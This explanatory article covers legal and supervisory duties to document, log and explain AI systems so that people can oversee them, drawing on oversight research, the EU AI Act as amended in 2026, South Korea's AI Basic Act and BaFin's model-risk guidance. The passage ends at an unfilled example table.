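# Explanation and documentation duties as a means of human control over AI processes

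## What it takes to steer an AI process

Explanation and documentation duties are legal and supervisory requirements on organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). These organisations must document how a system works and where it fails, keep automatic records while it runs, and explain its outputs to the people who rely on them or are affected by them. Regulators use this material to check compliance, and courts and complainants use it to find out what went wrong. The duties are also meant to help people control the system while it is in use. An organisation that can interpret outputs and notice failures has a better chance of overriding, correcting or switching off the system in time.

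It is disputed whether explanation and documentation duties help people control AI processes. Much of the disagreement is about how far information gives people the power to act. A hospital can have a complete technical file on a diagnostic tool but nobody on shift with time to question the tool's findings. A factory worker can halt a robot that has a good stop button without having read any documentation, though she still has to know when to press it.

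### The parties and the information they receive

An AI process in daily use involves at least four parties. The provider develops the system, or has another firm develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The operator is the organisation that runs the system in its own work. The EU AI Act calls this organisation the "deployer" and uses "operator" more broadly to include providers, importers and distributors as well. The overseer is a person the operator assigns to monitor the system and intervene in it. Affected persons, such as patients, job applicants or borrowers, bear the consequences.

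*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for oversight and applies it to software that analyses CT scans of the head. The software highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage (bleeding). A vendor supplies it and a hospital runs it. Radiologists see its outputs as they read the scans, and they sign the final report. The patient depends on the result and may never learn that software was involved.

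These parties receive information in several forms. Documentation describes how the provider built and tested the system, its intended use and its limits; for the CT tool, this would include which scanners and patient groups the training images came from. In the instructions for use, the provider tells the operator what the system can do, how to oversee it and where it fails, for instance that accuracy drops when the patient moved during the scan or has had surgery. A log is an automatic record of events while the system runs, such as every flag the tool raised and how the radiologist responded. An output explanation is an account of why the system produced a particular output; in the CT tool, a heatmap over the suspect region comes closest.

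None of these is enough alone. A radiologist who has only the heatmap does not know how often such heatmaps are misleading. One who has only the instructions knows that the tool is less reliable for patients who have had surgery, but still has to notice that today's patient is one of them.

### The loop of monitoring and intervention

Steering an AI process means changing what it does, by overriding an output, altering a setting or limit, stopping the process, or having the model corrected. It is the active part of human oversight, which Gaube and colleagues define as deliberate activity by people who monitor an AI system and intervene in it to reduce risk. They judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Because oversight is deliberate, someone who merely works near the system is not overseeing it. The operator has to assign the role, train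 the person who fills it and give it a place in the organisation.

The framework treats oversight as a control loop, like a thermostat holding a room at a set temperature. The overseer monitors the process, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, decides what to do, and then intervenes or leaves the process alone. She then monitors it again, because an intervention changes the situation. Suppose the CT tool flags a scan as a probable haemorrhage. The radiologist compares the marked region with the rest of the image, earlier scans and the patient's history. She suspects a calcium deposit, which the software can mistake for blood. She weighs the risk of a needless referral against that of a missed bleed, overrides the flag and rewrites the tool's draft report. If doubt remains, she asks a colleague for a second reading, which also checks her override.

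Much of the work of steering an AI process happens before or after an intervention. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) draw on Thomas Sheridan, a theorist of how humans supervise automated machines. He divided the supervisor's job into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning for the next time. Monitoring is the hardest to do well over long periods, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. Since the job also includes planning, teaching and learning, documentation and instructions are useful before the system runs, when the operator decides how to set it up, and logs are useful afterwards.

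The loop also runs at different speeds. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers of oversight, each with its own people and means of intervention.

| Layer | Overseers in the head-CT example | What they monitor | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists who write the reports | Flags, scores and heatmaps for one patient, next to the image and the clinical history | Override or ignore the output, reorder the cases, seek a second opinion |
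| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports over weeks or months | Recalibrate or retrain the model, redesign alerts, restrict or suspend its use |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators | Audit findings, reports of harm, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Demand retraining, restrict deployment, withdraw approval |

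The layers depend on one another. A radiologist who overrides a false alarm corrects only one report, and the tool will make the same mistake with the next patient. If she reports it, the safety team may find in the log that her colleagues override the same kind of flag, a pattern that no single case reveals. The hospital can then suspend the tool for that group of patients and send the evidence to the vendor. This process fails easily, and Gaube and colleagues list incomplete logs and averages that hide clinically important errors among the possible causes.

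They also distinguish the requirements for monitoring from those for intervention. To monitor a process, the overseer needs access to the relevant cues and has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Logs, explanations and uncertainty estimates help make the cues available, while documentation and training help the overseer interpret them. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation, and the action has to be feasible given its cost, the effort it takes and the harm a mistaken intervention could do. Better information improves the overseer's understanding but does little to give them authority or reduce the cost of intervening.

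### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar division by asking what must be true of the overseer. They take the reduction of risk as the main aim of oversight and argue that a person is effective in it if and only if four conditions hold:

1. Causal power: the overseer can make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button. With a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. A mere observer fails this condition, and so does a person with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.
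2. Epistemic access: the overseer has sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, which includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. Complete knowledge is unnecessary.
3. Self-control: the overseer can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can defeat this, as can a job so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind wanders.
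4. Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests. A racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly may have power, knowledge and self-control, and is no safeguard.

This list comes from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues leave words like "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose because what counts as sufficient or fitting differs between an insulin pump and a hiring tool. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The list is therefore more useful for finding out why an arrangement fails than for certifying that one works.

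It has a sharper implication for responsibility. Causal power, epistemic access and self-control together are what Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility, so that an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. It follows that an overseer who lacks any of the three is not morally responsible for reducing the risk, whatever the job description says. (They warn against carrying this over into law, where definitions of responsibility vary.)

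Explanation and documentation mainly give overseers epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder overseers and match each to the conditions it usually affects. They group transparent algorithms, explanations of outputs, what-if analyses and log files under "system understandability", which they link to epistemic access alone. Causal power depends on built-in ways to intervene, adjustable settings, training, expertise in the field and enough time to act. Sterz and colleagues find the same split in the EU AI Act's article on human oversight, which has some provisions on understanding the system and others on overriding or stopping it.

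Sterz and colleagues raise the possibility that a duty to keep records could even discourage intervention. An overseer who must file a report after every override, and who fears having no good explanation, may let a doubtful output stand. Power and knowledge may also be less separate in practice than in theory. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one.

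### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

An overseer who meets all four conditions at first can stop meeting some of them through habit. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough or, in the wording that Sterz and colleagues adopt, to use it "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias becomes more likely as the system improves, because when a tool is nearly always right, an overseer with other work has good reason to do that work instead of checking. If nothing bad happens for a while, inattention can become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

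The order in which overseers receive information also affects their judgment. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant before forming a view of the case tends to notice the evidence that fits the score. Withholding the output until the overseer has formed her own view may help.

Appropriate reliance means following a system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. General suspicion does not achieve this, because it also leads people to override correct outputs. Suppose the CT tool gives a yes-or-no answer on 100 scans and gets 95 right. A radiologist who always follows it makes five errors. A more suspicious colleague overrides four of the five wrong answers, but also six right ones. She makes seven errors, one that she missed and six that she introduced.

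Gaube and colleagues describe three aims of oversight, each harder than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the overseer has to spot inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires the overseer to rely on the system appropriately, to the point where the two together do better than either would alone. Counting the errors that overseers catch can show success at error detection, but it doesn't measure synergy.

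### Tracking and tracing

The four conditions describe a person, while a philosophical account of "meaningful human control" covers the whole arrangement of people and machines. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many states agreed that humans should stay in control of lethal force, but policy-makers and designers lacked a detailed theory of what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

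Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so that if either had been different, the system would have behaved differently in the appropriate way. The idea borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if the belief would change with the truth. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on the pictures because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it had learned to detect snow. To track wolves, it would have to answer "wolf" when shown a wolf and not when shown a husky, across a wide range of backgrounds. Good results on familiar pictures could not establish that it would. An explanation that marked the snow as the deciding feature could have exposed the fault.

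Tracing requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understands the system and their own moral position towards it. In a split-second emergency, for example, pilots defer by default to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. A pilot may still be responsible for a collision that the system prevented him from avoiding, if he failed to check beforehand what the system would let him do. But his check relies on the work of engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if they failed in their part, responsibility traces back to them. On this view, usable documentation is part of the control arrangement, because the pilot cannot make his check without it.

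The account requires more than a person's presence in the loop. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. In one respect, though, the account is more permissive than the four conditions. The reasons that a system tracks may be those of designers or legislators, so the system can be under meaningful control even if its behaviour does not always follow the wishes of the person on shift. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave it to further normative argument to settle whose reasons count in a given case and how reliably the system must respond to them. Later researchers have tried to make the conditions measurable. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for instance, combines behavioural data with questionnaires for drivers of partly automated cars.

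### When information becomes control

Writing down what a system should do does not make the system do it. Baum and colleagues argue that for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, a written agenda of purposes and limits remains mere intent unless some mechanism makes the agent respond to it. Similarly, what people learn about a system has to be acted on. If a radiologist has read that the CT tool tends to miss small bleeds, and she sees a low score for a patient whose symptoms worry her, her knowledge is useful, but the patient is no safer until somebody acts on it.

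People disagree about when information about an AI process gives someone control over it. Those who favour documenting the whole process expect people to intervene under rules the hospital set in advance, such as who takes a second look and at what threshold. Others want the radiologist to see, when making the decision, why the score is low for this patient. Critics doubt that either approach helps someone who lacks the time or authority to hold up the queue, and they suspect that the documentation is mostly used to assign blame.

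## What the law requires to be documented, explained and open to intervention

The European Union adopted its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on the providers and operators of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. It says rules are needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a prediction or took an action, which makes it hard to judge whether the system unfairly disadvantaged a job applicant or a benefit claimant.

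The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postponed the high-risk duties, the earliest of which now apply from December 2027, and eased some of the paperwork. The articles on logging, instructions for use, human oversight and operators' duties kept their wording. The law firm Osborne Clarke's markup, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the changes line by line.

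The duties require the provider to inform the authorities and the operator, and the operator to inform the overseer. Logs and incident reports then carry information back to the provider.

| Duty | Who must produce it | Who receives it | Act of control it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider, before the system goes on sale | Authorities and the bodies that assess products | Refusing approval, ordering corrections, withdrawing the system |
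| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider builds in the recording; provider and operator each keep the logs they control | Provider and operator; authorities when they investigate | Noticing failures, tracing their causes, having the model corrected |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Operator | Choosing and setting up the system, interpreting its outputs |
| Oversight measures (Article 14) | Provider builds them in or specifies them for the operator | Overseers | Overriding or reversing outputs, stopping the system |
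| Staffing, monitoring and reporting (Article 26) | Operator | Overseers; provider and authorities receive the reports | Giving overseers authority, suspending use |

### Technical documentation

The provider must write the technical documentation before it sells the system or puts it into service, keep it up to date, and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents, which include the system's intended purpose, its general logic and main design choices, where the training data came from, dated and signed test reports, and the expected accuracy, overall and for the groups on whom operators will use the system.

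The amended Article 11 requires this file to demonstrate compliance and to give national authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that assess certain products before sale) the information they need to check it. Operators have no right to the file under Article 11, so a hospital that buys the head-CT tool cannot insist on reading the test reports and depends on what the vendor includes in the instructions for use.

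The file can still affect what the radiologist can do. Annex IV requires the provider to assess in writing which oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures that help operators interpret its outputs. If the provider never considered how a radiologist might recognise a false alarm, its file will have a gap, which a competent assessor should find before the tool reaches a hospital.

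Under the Omnibus, small and medium-sized companies, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may supply the Annex IV information in a simplified form that the Commission must design. It also specifies in more detail what a provider must hand over when another organisation takes on its role. For example, an employer that buys a general text-analysis system and turns it into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

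### Logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logged events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the operator in use. The provider and the operator must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An operator that uses the system through the provider's servers may control few of the logs.

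The Act largely lets the provider choose which events to log. A draft European standard, which iTeh's *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces in part, is more specific. Events in the draft include changes in inputs, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality, as well as expected changes that fail to occur. The provider has to set a level of traceability according to the hazards it has identified. Where harm would be irreversible, for example, the logs have to be kept long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it.

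The same draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition is more useful to investigators than to overseers, although the draft also has a clause on events that support the operator's monitoring.

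Article 12 does not list human overrides among the events to record. It requires the log to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. A hospital's safety team can therefore see that radiologists keep overriding the same kind of flag only if the vendor or the hospital's own software records the overrides.

### How much explanation Article 13 demands

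Article 13(1), as it stands in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the operation of a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It prescribes this result but not how to achieve it. The type and degree of transparency must allow both the provider and the deployer to meet their own obligations, which for the deployer include monitoring the system and suspending it when it becomes dangerous.

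The rest of the article concerns the instructions for use, which have to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". (Completeness and concision will often conflict.) The instructions must cover at least:

- the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could lower it;
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse;
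- where appropriate, performance for particular groups and specifications for the input data;
- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance;
- the oversight measures under Article 14, including technical measures that help operators interpret outputs;
- maintenance needs and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

Nothing in this list plainly requires an explanation of each output. Two further items come close, and both begin with "where applicable". One covers the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This item does not require a provider to build such capabilities, so a provider whose system lacks them has nothing to describe. The other covers information that enables operators to interpret the output. A table showing how often each range of scores proved right in testing could satisfy this without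 addressing any individual case.

Interpreting an output differs from explaining it. Suppose the CT tool gives a scan a score of 0.8. The radiologist interprets the score correctly if she knows that about eight in ten scans with that score showed a bleed in testing, and that the proportion is lower for patients who have had surgery. An explanation of the output would tell her why this scan scored 0.8.

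The Act's preamble favours the narrower reading. *Recital 72*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, describes operators who understand how a system works, evaluate its functionality and comprehend its strengths and limitations, all of which concern the system as a whole. The recital adds that instructions should suit what the intended operators can be expected to know and, where appropriate, include examples of the system's limitations and of uses the provider has ruled out. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. Article 86 of the Act provides a further argument for the narrower reading, because the legislators did write "explanations" there when they wanted people to learn about a particular decision.

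Even with the qualifiers in paragraph 3, a system arguably fails Article 13(1) if deployers can't use its output "appropriately". The radiologist can compare a flag with the image in front of her, but a recruiter whose software ranks job applicants from 1 to 100 can't compare the ranking with their future performance. If nothing indicates what drove the ranking, the recruiter can follow it or ignore it but can hardly use it appropriately.

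Article 13 seems to require output explanations only where operators cannot use the outputs appropriately without them. No court has ruled on this because the article does not apply yet. For now, each provider has to judge how much transparency is enough for its own product.

### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the operator to carry out, or both.

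Paragraph 4 then lists five things that the system, as supplied, must enable overseers to do.

Under point (a), overseers must be able to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies. They therefore need to be able to apply the instructions for use to the system while it is running. For example, a radiologist who has learned that movement blurs the scan and lowers accuracy also needs some way to see that a particular patient moved.

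Point (b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly where the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. It does not require the provider to measure how strongly the product induces the bias or to reduce it below some level, and legal scholars have criticised this limitation.

Point (c) concerns correct interpretation of the output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Like Article 13, it refers to available tools but does not require particular ones. Heatmaps would count, and a display of the system's uncertainty might too.

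Point (d) requires that overseers be able to act on what they know, by deciding in any particular situation not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. These last three actions require different things of the product. A recruiter can disregard a ranking on her screen without the software's help. To override it, she needs a way to put her own decision in its place. If the software sent rejection letters overnight, she must be able to reverse their effect by finding the applicants and reopening their files.

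Point (e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters most for physical systems. Cutting the power to a surgical robot mid-incision may be more dangerous than letting it finish the movement, so the provider has to work out in advance how the system can halt safely.

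Points (a) to (c) correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and points (d) and (e) to causal power. All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". They describe what overseers must be able to do, but paragraph 4 does not oblige an overseer to override anything. Paragraph 5 is stricter for high-risk remote biometric identification systems. The operator may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

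### What the operator must do

An overseer may be unable to use a working override function because her manager forbids it or her shift leaves no time. The provider cannot solve this problem, and the Act leaves it to the operator. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define "authority", and the article does not mention time or workload, unless "support" includes them. Operators remain free to organise their own resources when they implement the oversight measures.

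Operators must also take appropriate measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions. This gives the instructions legal weight, so a hospital that uses the CT tool on a type of scan they exclude breaches its own duty. Operators must ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, to the extent that they control those data.

The strongest requirement is to suspend use. An operator that monitors a system and has reason to think it may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. "Risk" here means a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, so one false alarm would not normally trigger the duty. After a serious incident, the operator must immediately inform the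 provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. These reports may lead the provider to correct the model for every operator that uses it.

Under the Act, banks and other financial institutions count as fulfilling their monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. Guidance from financial supervisors therefore largely determines how they monitor their models.

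### Explanations for the people affected

A borrower who has been refused credit may also have a right to an explanation, which the borrower needs in order to contest the decision. The overseer needs information earlier, in time to change what the system does.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an operator makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. It covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must then explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This explanation does not necessarily include the model's internal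 workings. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The main law that may already require such explanations is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. It is aimed mainly at decisions without real human involvement, but it can still apply when a human signs off at the end. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

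In February 2025, the Court specified what such information must contain in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company's credit agency had actually applied to her data. It could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. If the agency claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides.

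An explanation that helps a borrower may be of little use to an overseer. If an applicant learns that she would have got the loan with 300 euros more monthly income, she can check whether the lender recorded her income correctly. A credit officer deciding whether to override the refusal also needs to know how reliable the model is for applicants like her. The two sets of duties are linked in one respect, however, because the operator owes the explanation under Article 86 and will have trouble giving it if the provider's instructions leave it unable to interpret the output.

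### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities that will supervise compliance were late. The duties in Articles 11 to 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The CT tool would normally belong to the later group, as a medical device.

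A transitional rule will delay their effect further. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The rule applies by type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sold a single unit of the CT tool before August 2028 may keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

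The duties may also be narrower or take another form for some products. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and to limit the corresponding provider duties there. This power does not cover Article 26. Machinery, including the factory robot with the stop button, is no longer directly subject to the Act's high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

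Article 86 is in a part of the Act that the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the rules that define that category do not apply until December 2027. It is therefore doubtful whether a rejected applicant can already rely on the article. The GDPR right is not affected by this delay. Since February 2025, operators have also had a duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, so operators must now take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level.

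### Guidelines and standards still in progress

Providers and operators have little official guidance on what words like "sufficiently" and "appropriate" mean. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on how to tell whether a system is high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, they were still a draft when the Omnibus took effect in late July. They deal with who has to comply and do not settle how much transparency or oversight is enough. The Commission has to issue separate guidelines on the requirements themselves, and under the Omnibus these must also cover the operator's duties in Article 26.

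Technical standards will probably matter more in practice. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC develop them at the Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act.

The first standard to reach this stage was EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard takes legal effect. It covers the provider's quality management system, the internal procedures that keep its products compliant. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that the presumption extends to Article 17, on quality management. A provider that follows EN 18286 in full therefore gains no presumption that its instructions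 are clear or that its stop button works.

The standards most relevant to human control were still drafts. The logging draft went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. The transparency draft, listed in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is meant for providers in any sector. The human oversight draft was open to public comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN, the German standards institute.

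The oversight draft covers several matters that Article 14 leaves vague. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also includes clauses on the time available to react, overload, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. "Disregard", "override", "reverse" and the transition to a safe state each have their own functional requirements. One clause concerns testing for automation bias, which would go beyond the awareness of that bias mentioned in Article 14(4)(b).

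Because standards may largely determine what the Act's open wording means in practice, the process for writing them is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that the Commission had not done enough to make private standard-setting bodies transparent and accountable. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 with a letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In May 2026 the Ombudsman wrote again, acknowledging that the Commission's reply had clarified how it monitors the process and how its officials take part in the committee that drafts the standards.

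### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has put explanation, documentation and human supervision into a single article. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 34 applies to "high-impact" AI, a category that includes medical devices, hiring and loan assessment. Businesses that provide such AI, or products and services based on it, must take measures in these areas:

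- a plan for managing risks;
- a plan for explaining, as far as technically feasible, the AI's final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data;
- a plan for protecting users;
- human management and supervision of the AI;
- documents that allow others to verify the measures taken for safety and reliability.

The Korean article is more direct about explanation than the EU's Article 13 because it explicitly requires an explanation of the system's results and the criteria behind them. However, it requires this only "as far as technically feasible", which may favour providers whose models are hardest to explain. The article is much less detailed on human supervision, which it requires without listing what the supervisor must be able to understand, override or stop. It leaves such detail to secondary rules and guidance.

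The Korean law also divides responsibility differently, placing its duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. People and organisations that merely receive such products count as "users" and have no duties comparable to an operator's under Article 26. The Act states a general principle that people affected by an AI's results should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria, as far as is technically and reasonably possible.

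The Korean duties took effect almost two years before the earliest of the EU's high-risk duties, but the penalties for breaching them are small. Administrative fines cannot exceed 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), and a business that breaches Article 34 risks a fine mainly if it then disobeys an order to correct the breach. The science ministry also announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

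## The case for documenting the whole process and fixing when people step in

Banks have used statistical models to grant credit for decades, and their supervisors have long had views on how to control these models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models as early as 1997, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). In this tradition, control covers the whole decision process, not only the moment when someone looks at an output. The firm documents the process so that others can check it, and decides in advance when a person has to step in.

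Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, applied this view to AI in 2021. The principles in *Big data and artificial intelligence* are preliminary ideas for minimum requirements, which firms can already use as guidance. They cover algorithms that prepare decisions as well as those that make them.

The argument starts from the point that nobody can judge an algorithm apart from its use. An algorithm that works well in one setting may give useless results in another, and the results depend on the data that go in. BaFin therefore looks at the process "from the data source to the data sink", the sink being where the results end up in the business. Suppose a bank has an accurate credit model, but branch staff type monthly incomes into a field meant for annual ones. Someone who examined only the model would miss the mistake. People can also systematically misread correct results, which BaFin counts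 as a source of bias.

The argument is stronger at scale because modern AI methods tend to be complex, need frequent recalibration and automate a great deal. Complexity makes a single result hard to verify. Frequent recalibration means that a model reviewed in spring may have been replaced by autumn, and automation repeats one mistake across thousands of decisions. An employee who checks outputs one by one can do little about these problems. The firm has to decide where its people should focus, and it will probably decide better in advance than an employee will with a queue of cases waiting.

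Documentation matters all the more because BaFin generally does not approve algorithms before firms use them, with exceptions such as the internal models that banks and insurers use to calculate their capital requirements. It examines processes and raises objections based on risk, so it needs to be able to reconstruct what a firm did. A firm's senior management remains responsible for all significant business decisions, including those based on algorithms, and needs enough technical expertise to bear that responsibility.

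### Three documentation steps

BaFin asks for enough documentation for the firm, its auditors and its supervisors to verify the algorithm and the underlying model. It divides the work into model selection, calibration and training, and validation.

When selecting a model, the firm records whether it suits the application, how well it performs statistically, and how complex, interpretable and auditable it is. The firm must weigh any gain in predictive quality against the added complexity and give its reasons if it chooses a complex model. Suppose a bank chooses a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, over a simple scoring formula because the forest identified more future defaulters in testing. If that advantage has disappeared two years later, the bank can see from its records that its reason for accepting the complexity no longer holds, and which simpler model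 it can go back to.

BaFin's staff have since stated the preference for simplicity more bluntly. In *AI at banks and insurers*, Albers, Fahrenwaldt and colleagues (2024) want firms to favour simple models over black boxes where the results are comparable. According to BaFin's topic page for the industry, *Big data, artificial intelligence and machine learning*, better predictions can still justify a black box, although the model risk may be greater. Tools that explain a black box are of limited help, since they are themselves models with assumptions and weaknesses. Albers and colleagues mention cases in which such tools failed to identify a protected characteristic as a significant factor, even though the algorithm had based its proposed decision on it.

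When a firm calibrates a model, it adjusts the settings until the results fit the data. It documents the settings it chose, its reasons, and how it selected the training data. If the decisions are highly sensitive to risk, BaFin wants the firm to store the training data itself. Otherwise it may be enough to describe the selection process and the structure of the data, for example in statistical summaries. If the model goes wrong for one group of customers, staff can use these records to check whether the group was properly represented in the training data. They can then add the missing cases and retrain the model, or restore the earlier settings. Frequent retraining makes this harder, because it is difficult to tell routine maintenance from a real change to the model. According to BaFin, firms therefore need a good justification for retraining often.

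Validation checks that a model is fit for its purpose. It takes place before the firm starts using the algorithm and again at fixed intervals. Someone who took no part in building the model should carry out the first validation or at least review it. The firm also has to document which events will trigger an extra validation. BaFin lists systematic changes in the input data, economic shocks, changes in the law and the crossing of a threshold during use. After a validation, the firm may recalibrate or replace the algorithm. Written triggers also make it easier to interrupt a profitable process, because whoever wants to do so can point to the rule instead of having to argue the case from scratch.

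BaFin concedes that the steps overlap in practice. A firm has to compare several models to choose one, and it may not learn how good they are until it has calibrated and validated them.

### The three-threshold procedure

Many arrangements for human involvement amount to a person approving whatever the algorithm produces. BaFin wants employees' involvement to bring real benefits, and offers a procedure with three thresholds as one way to achieve this. The firm defines in advance which situations call for closer scrutiny:

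1. Once a result crosses the first threshold, a person has to approve it, even if the process is otherwise automatic.
2. Beyond the second threshold, the person may approve it only after an additional review of the input data for peculiarities such as outliers.
3. Beyond the final threshold, nobody may approve the result for the time being. This is the "stopping rule". The firm interrupts the process and examines the model, which may lead it to recalibrate the model or choose a new one. Approval can follow only after this review and any necessary changes to the result.

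BaFin gives no figures, but it indicates that the thing to measure is how far the algorithm's result differs from the applicable standard. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a bank might apply the procedure to 1,000 loan applications. The bank estimates each applicant's probability of default twice, once with its established scoring formula and once with a new machine-learning model. The thresholds apply to the gap between the two estimates.

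| Gap between the estimates | Applications | What the bank does | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
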